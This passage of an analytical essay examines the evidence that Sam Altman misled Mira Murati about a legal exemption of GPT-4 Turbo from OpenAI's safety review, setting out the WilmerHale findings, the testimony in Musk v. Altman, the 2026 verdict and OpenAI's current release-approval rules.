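Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December, and OpenAI announced the results of the firm's review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives. It considered the management and governance issues that the old directors had known about and others it found itself. Sutskever's memo had told three of those directors about the exchange, so WilmerHale should have examined it. But the summary does not mention the exchange, GPT-4 Turbo or the DSB, and it does not name the executives the lawyers interviewed.

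WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former directors had led to his dismissal. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The firm also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and partners. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary of the findings did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

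The finding about product safety can be reconciled with McCauley's later testimony that the exchange contributed to the dismissal. A director could have believed that GPT-4 Turbo was harmless and still objected to Altman inventing a legal opinion about it.

Other parts of the summary support this reading. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately gave their reasons for dismissing him. Its list of matters that did not prompt the dismissal does not include his statements to directors and colleagues.

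Still, safety was surely part of why the directors cared. They knew of three disputes about the DSB, including the unapproved test in India. WilmerHale may have meant only that the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous. If it meant that safety procedures played no part in their decision, McCauley's sworn testimony contradicts it. OODA Loop (2024) quoted Taylor as calling the dismissal "simply a breakdown in trust", which leaves the same question open.

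Gerut took the review to mean that the directors should not have fired Altman. That goes further than the summary, because directors may be right to dismiss a chief executive even when they do not have to. The summary also does not show that WilmerHale believed Altman about the lawyers. The firm could have concluded that he lied to Murati and still thought a lie she caught in time did not require his removal.

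WilmerHale criticised the old directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. That criticism fits the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and if Altman had relied on another lawyer's advice, he had no chance to say so before he lost his job.

There is also some reason to doubt the committee's independence. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes texts from the weekend after the dismissal in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should become directors. Taylor was one of the candidates. Altman testified that he had needed reassurance about the new board before he would return, and that the old directors had made the appointments. But Taylor owed his seat to the settlement that restored Altman, and he then helped to oversee the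 review of Altman's conduct. This is a good reason to want the full findings and not only the committee's summary, though it does not discredit WilmerHale's work.

### Altman's answers under oath

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard about the exchange in video depositions from Murati and McCauley. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports McCauley as saying that Altman claimed the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo before "its launch in India". The report probably combines two separate incidents, since the Indian test involved an earlier version of GPT-4.

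Altman testified on 12 May 2026, six days after the jury watched Murati's deposition. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026).

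Molo then asked about Murati. The Ringer (2026) reports that Altman did not want "to speak to the exact words she used". When Molo suggested that she had in essence accused him of dishonesty, Altman said "OK". He was at most accepting that she had made the accusation, not that it was true.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports a clearer denial. Molo listed Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman answered that he was not aware of their statements but did not agree. He probably knew something of Murati's testimony, which the press had covered widely. He may only have been refusing to accept Molo's version of it, since WIRED reports that he asked Molo to cite specific testimony.

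Molo went through a long list of people who had called Altman dishonest, including the founders of the rival company Anthropic, and raised complaints from Altman's time at Loopt, a start-up Altman had run nearly 15 years earlier. Lopatto and Field (2026) write in their live notes that this went on for more than ten minutes and that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, wanted to move on. The list may have damaged Altman's reputation, but it was a poor way to find out what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo or why. Molo could have shown Altman his own message to Murati and asked which lawyer had given him the advice, but none of these accounts describes Molo doing so.

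Altman blamed the dismissal on "misunderstandings". *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, by Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board". His explanation would fit his having misunderstood Kwon. But he was talking about his dealings with the directors, and the reports do not show him using it to explain what he told Murati.

OpenAI's lawyers also answered in general terms. According to California Insider, they called the attack on Altman's honesty "character assassination", and Sarah Eddy countered that every other witness had contradicted Musk's testimony. Courthouse News reported that Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury that the arguments about the 2023 dismissal were a distraction. Microsoft shared the DSB with OpenAI and should have known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through it, but the report of Cohen's closing argument does not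 mention this.

Kwon does not appear to have given a public account of the exchange. His silence and OpenAI's are weak evidence against Altman. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential, and disclosing some of it may force it to disclose more. OpenAI therefore had a reason to say nothing even if Kwon's account would have helped Altman.

### Murati's support for Altman and the interests on each side

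Murati's testimony was more favourable to Altman than the headlines about lying suggested. She called her criticism of him "completely management related" and said she had been asking him to lead with clarity and not undermine her work. She supported his return after his dismissal because she thought OpenAI might fall apart.

These statements make it less likely that Murati saw the exchange as proof that Altman was indifferent to safety. They are weaker evidence of whether she trusted him, because people who had serious doubts about Altman also wanted him back. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, signed the letter calling for his return because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever signed too, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien,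 2026) reports that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati could likewise have wanted Altman back while believing that he had lied to her about the lawyers.

Musk had a commercial interest in discrediting Altman. He owned a competitor, xAI, which had become part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and he was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. Days before the trial, he texted Brockman that the two would soon be "the most hated men in America". So his lawyers had a reason to dwell on Altman's honesty even where it did little to support his legal claims. Altman was defending his job and his reputation while OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

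Some of the other witnesses had less at stake. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000, according to Piedmont Exedra. But he had no first-hand knowledge of the exchange, so his fee matters little in establishing what happened. Campbell, whom Musk's side also called, told the jury that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. That did not help Musk, which makes her criticism of OpenAI more credible, but she did not witness the exchange either.

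### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said substantial evidence supported the finding.

Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of enriching themselves unjustly. The law set deadlines of two and three years for these claims. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the questions about the deadlines first, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only those questions. They made no finding on whether Altman had lied to Murati.

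The jury probably would not have made a finding about the exchange even if Musk had sued in time. His claims concerned what Altman and Brockman had done with a charity he had helped fund. The exchange was relevant mainly to Altman's credibility and to whether OpenAI had taken its safety mission seriously. Jurors could have ruled for either side whether or not they accepted Murati's account.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The Ringer called a reversal unlikely because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. If Musk won, the immediate question would be whether he had sued in time. Altman and perhaps Kwon might testify again at a new trial, but a jury would still not need to decide what Kwon had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

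### Who can exempt a release now

OpenAI's current rules on releases come mainly from its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under an April 2025 revision, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence on a model's risks and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the directors can reverse it.

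The revised framework covers every frontier model (one of the most capable yet made) that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, as well as smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. People could still disagree about a successor like GPT-4 Turbo, because someone would have to decide whether it was a new frontier model or a modest update. Lawyers could advise on the wording, but among OpenAI's executives, Altman would probably make the final decision.

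The directors now have a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in September 2024 could delay a release until it had resolved any safety concerns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a director of the nonprofit but not of the for-profit company, which gives him some distance from the business. This is a stronger check than the directors had in 2023, but the committee still needs to know about a release before it can stop one. An executive could therefore mislead it by wrongly saying that a model needed no review.

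Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field (2026). Their notes do not record which models these were, how long OpenAI waited, or any connection Kolter made between the committee's powers and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.
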